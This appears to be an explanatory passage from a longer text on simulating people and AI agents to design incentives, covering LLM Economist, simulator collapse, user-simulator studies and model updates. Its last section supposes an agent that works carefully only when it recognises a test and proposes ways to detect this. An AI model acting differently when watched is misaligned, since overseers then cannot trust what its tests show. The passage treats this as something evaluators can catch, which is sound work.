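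The virtual players in this study predicted how people would respond to a new incentive. They had learned from games with various mixtures of equal and proportional allocation, but none of these mixtures briefly excluded players and then readmitted them. Their simulated games under the learned rule still closely matched games with real people in surplus, inequality and survival. This is good evidence that models fitted to people's behaviour under some policies can sometimes predict their behaviour under a new one, at least when the new policy uses the same kinds of allocation in the same game.

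Koster and colleagues also used the simulation to predict that games under the learned rule would last 271 rounds on average. People played for at most 40 rounds in the first experiment, so this prediction has less support. A group might cooperate for 40 rounds and stop later because players get bored or find new ways to exploit the rule.

After studying the learned rule, the researchers wrote a simpler one that people could understand. It performed about as well and was more popular with players. For a government, this may be a better use of reinforcement learning than deploying the neural network, because citizens could read the simple rule and challenge it.

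In these games, the researchers wrote the rules of both the simulation and the "real" game, so the simulator couldn't omit a mechanism or contain a wrong growth rate. Only the players' behaviour could differ from what it predicted. A simulator of a real economy might also leave out some of the options people have. In a field trial of electricity prices, for example, households could buy batteries, change suppliers or ignore the bill.

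### Language-model workers with census-based personas

Collecting thousands of human games is expensive, so some researchers use language models as substitutes for people. *LLM Economist* gives each of 100 simulated workers a short biography, such as a teacher who supports public services or an entrepreneur who resents high taxes. The workers' skills follow the distribution of incomes in the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. Each worker chooses to work from 0 to 100 hours a week. Another language model acts as the designer and can change each bracket's tax rate by up to 20 percentage points at the start of each simulated tax year.

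With the seven US tax brackets, the learned schedule raised social welfare by 93% over the current US rates. A Saez tax that the researchers tuned by testing small changes to the schedule raised it by 114%. The tuned Saez tax also did better in a simpler setting with three brackets. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which claims an improvement over Saez solutions. In the three-bracket case, the Saez calculation started from the language model's schedule, so the formula might not have done as well without it.

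A 93% welfare gain from changing tax rates is suspiciously large, and the workers' utility function may partly explain it. In the seven-bracket setting, a worker loses utility if the language model judges that its persona would be dissatisfied with the tax. A mismatch of one bracket can halve the worker's utility. In one reported case, the final schedule removed almost all of this penalty. Much of the welfare gain may therefore come from the language model's judgment that its personas would be satisfied with the new tax.

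The match with census data is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers chose the workers' skills so that simulated incomes would fit the survey when everyone works 40 hours. The close fit confirms that they entered the data correctly. A designer choosing a tax needs to know how hours would change with tax rates, but the reported checks don't compare this response with measurements of real workers. The researchers also acknowledge that they sampled characteristics such as age and occupation from separate distributions, so the combinations in a persona may be unrealistic.

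The prompts give another reason to doubt that these workers add human realism. If a worker reduces its hours and its utility falls, the next prompt can include advice that its hours are too low and need to increase. A worker that follows this advice moves towards the maximum of a utility function that the researchers wrote, much as the agents in the AI Economist did. The biography may affect the worker's satisfaction, but the prompt supplies much of the reasoning about how to respond to incentives.

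Language-model workers could still help find problems before a human trial. In one simulation with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other as designer and left the third with about 25% less utility. Given this result, a researcher could look for majority exploitation in a human experiment, without treating the 25% as a forecast.

### Overfitting to one simulated user

A language model can also be a poor substitute for people because its responses are too uniform. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) studied policies that learn to deal with people by talking to a single simulated user. They found that these policies exploit the simulator's most common way of responding and then do badly with other simulators and with real users, a failure they call simulator collapse.

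Part of the cause is that developers train language models to give answers people like. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that the people who rate answers for this training systematically favour familiar text. The model learns to give typical answers and loses much of its variety. A population of simulated users then contains many copies of the same typical person.

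A collapsed simulator can lead a designer to choose the wrong payment even if it predicts the most common response correctly. Suppose a task is worth 10 to the designer, and 60% of workers will do it for 4 while the rest require 6. The collapsed simulator contains only the common type, so the designer pays 4 and expects a profit of 6 per worker. Only 60% of real workers accept, so the average profit is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. Paying 6 would bring in everyone and earn 4 per worker.

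Yu and colleagues tested two remedies on tasks involving persuasion, customer service and cooperation. The first prompts the simulator to describe a range of possible responses with their probabilities, then samples from that range. This improved success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9% over training with a single simulator. The second trains the policy together with a population of simulated users that also learn, which raised the gain to 14%. Yu and colleagues report a similar gain with real users.

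A more detailed human test supports the idea that the source of simulated behaviour matters. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained versions of the same assistant against different simulated users. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on what real users had written to chatbots. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, even though it had learned to score better with its own simulator. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real users' messages won 58.1%.

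Personas narrowed this gap but didn't close it. On a benchmark of real users' requests, training with the basic role-playing model produced a 55.4% win rate over the untrained assistant. Adding personas and realistic opening messages raised that to 61.3%, while the fitted simulator produced 68.4%. A larger role-playing model brought no clear benefit, but a larger fitted simulator increased the win rate to 75%. This suggests that giving simulated taxpayers personas or a larger model may help less than fitting them to records of how people responded to taxes. These results come from training assistants to write helpful replies, so the idea still needs a direct test on taxes.

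Suh and colleagues also found an easy way to detect the problem. Assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with the fitted simulator, while the assistant trained with the fitted simulator also did well with role-playing users. A designer could similarly train an incentive on one kind of simulated agent and test it on another. *MIMESIS* (2026) also supports using fitted simulators. Agents trained with its simulator, which had learned from human conversations, did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 on all nine unfamiliar simulated users.

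Success with many simulators doesn't guarantee success with people, and the amount of training can change how simulators compare. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), two policies each had an advantage with their own training simulator, of 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points, after four passes through the data. After eight passes, this pattern had disappeared. The researchers trained each policy only once and used 34 tasks, so chance may explain part of the change. This is still a reason to test a learned incentive at several points in training before concluding that one simulator is better than another.

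### When the real agents are also AI systems

A designer that sets incentives for AI agents can avoid much of this difficulty by testing the agents themselves. It can offer the same contract to a thousand copies, then reset them and offer a different one. People remember earlier offers and cannot be reset. Because the designer doesn't need to simulate the agents, its results depend less on a model of their behaviour. They still depend on the agents and their surroundings staying the same after deployment.

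#### Updates to the agent

An owner may replace the model behind an agent after the test, and even a better model can make a contract fail. In the earlier contract example, a payment of 90 per success was just enough to make the agent work carefully. Suppose an update raises the success rate of careless work from 10% to 20%, while careful work still succeeds 90% of the time and costs the agent 72. The agent then needs 72/0.7, or about 103, per success to work carefully. If the designer still pays 90, the agent works carelessly and the designer's profit falls from 45 to 10.

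*LLM Economist* gives some indirect evidence of how much the underlying model matters. The simulated economy reached 90.0% of the best achievable welfare with Llama 3.1, 97.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 98.2% with GPT-4o. The small difference between the two GPT models suggests that an incentive can keep working after some model updates. But the workers and the designer used the same model, so these figures don't show how much of the change came from the workers' responses. A designer can get better evidence by repeating a fixed set of test offers after each update.

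#### Unfamiliar partners and users

An agent may also respond differently when it meets other agents. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) measured how much one language model could persuade another. Claude Opus 4.6 had an effect of 0.46 on Gemma 4 but only 0.04 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Grok 4.20 had no measurable effect on Gemma 4, so the result depends on the pair of models, not just on how easy the target is to persuade. An agent that accepts a payment of 90 when a designer tests it alone might refuse the same offer after talking to another company's agent.

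Testing every pair of agents soon becomes impractical, and new agents may appear after the test. Researchers call the problem of working with unfamiliar partners zero-shot coordination. According to Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), a common approach is population-based training, in which an agent practises with a varied and changing set of partners. An incentive designer can apply this idea by testing payments in many mixed groups of agents and keeping some models out of training for a final test.

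Agents can also rank differently with unfamiliar users. Liu and colleagues report tool-use results in which Granite 4.0 made errors in 4% of its calls when instructions were in English, fewer than GPT-5, but in 40.5% when they were in Chinese, more than GPT-5. A company that tested both only in English would choose Granite, which would then make more errors than GPT-5 for its Chinese-speaking customers.

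Liu and colleagues add that AI agents often focus on getting the right answer and neglect delays and financial costs. They recommend tests with redundant tools and hidden usage fees to see whether an agent takes either into account. If an agent ignores a tool's price, an incentive that raises the price won't change which tool it uses, even if the simulator accurately predicts what a cost-conscious agent would do.

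#### Agents that recognise a test

Agents that recognise tests pose a different problem, because more testing can then be misleading. Suppose an agent always works carefully when it recognises a test, but otherwise only if it is paid at least 90. A designer that tests a payment of 50 will see careful work and conclude that 50 is enough. Testing a thousand copies of the agent would lead to the same wrong conclusion, so a larger test would not help.

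This is easier to investigate with agents than with people because agents can be copied. The designer can give identical copies the same real task and payment, but add signs of a test, such as placeholder names or unusually tidy files, for only half of them. If the two groups behave differently, the signs affect the agent's response to the payment. Finding no difference is less conclusive, since the agent may rely on signs that the designer did not think to vary. The designer can therefore also hide occasional test offers among ordinary work and compare the results with what the agent delivers when it isn't being tested.
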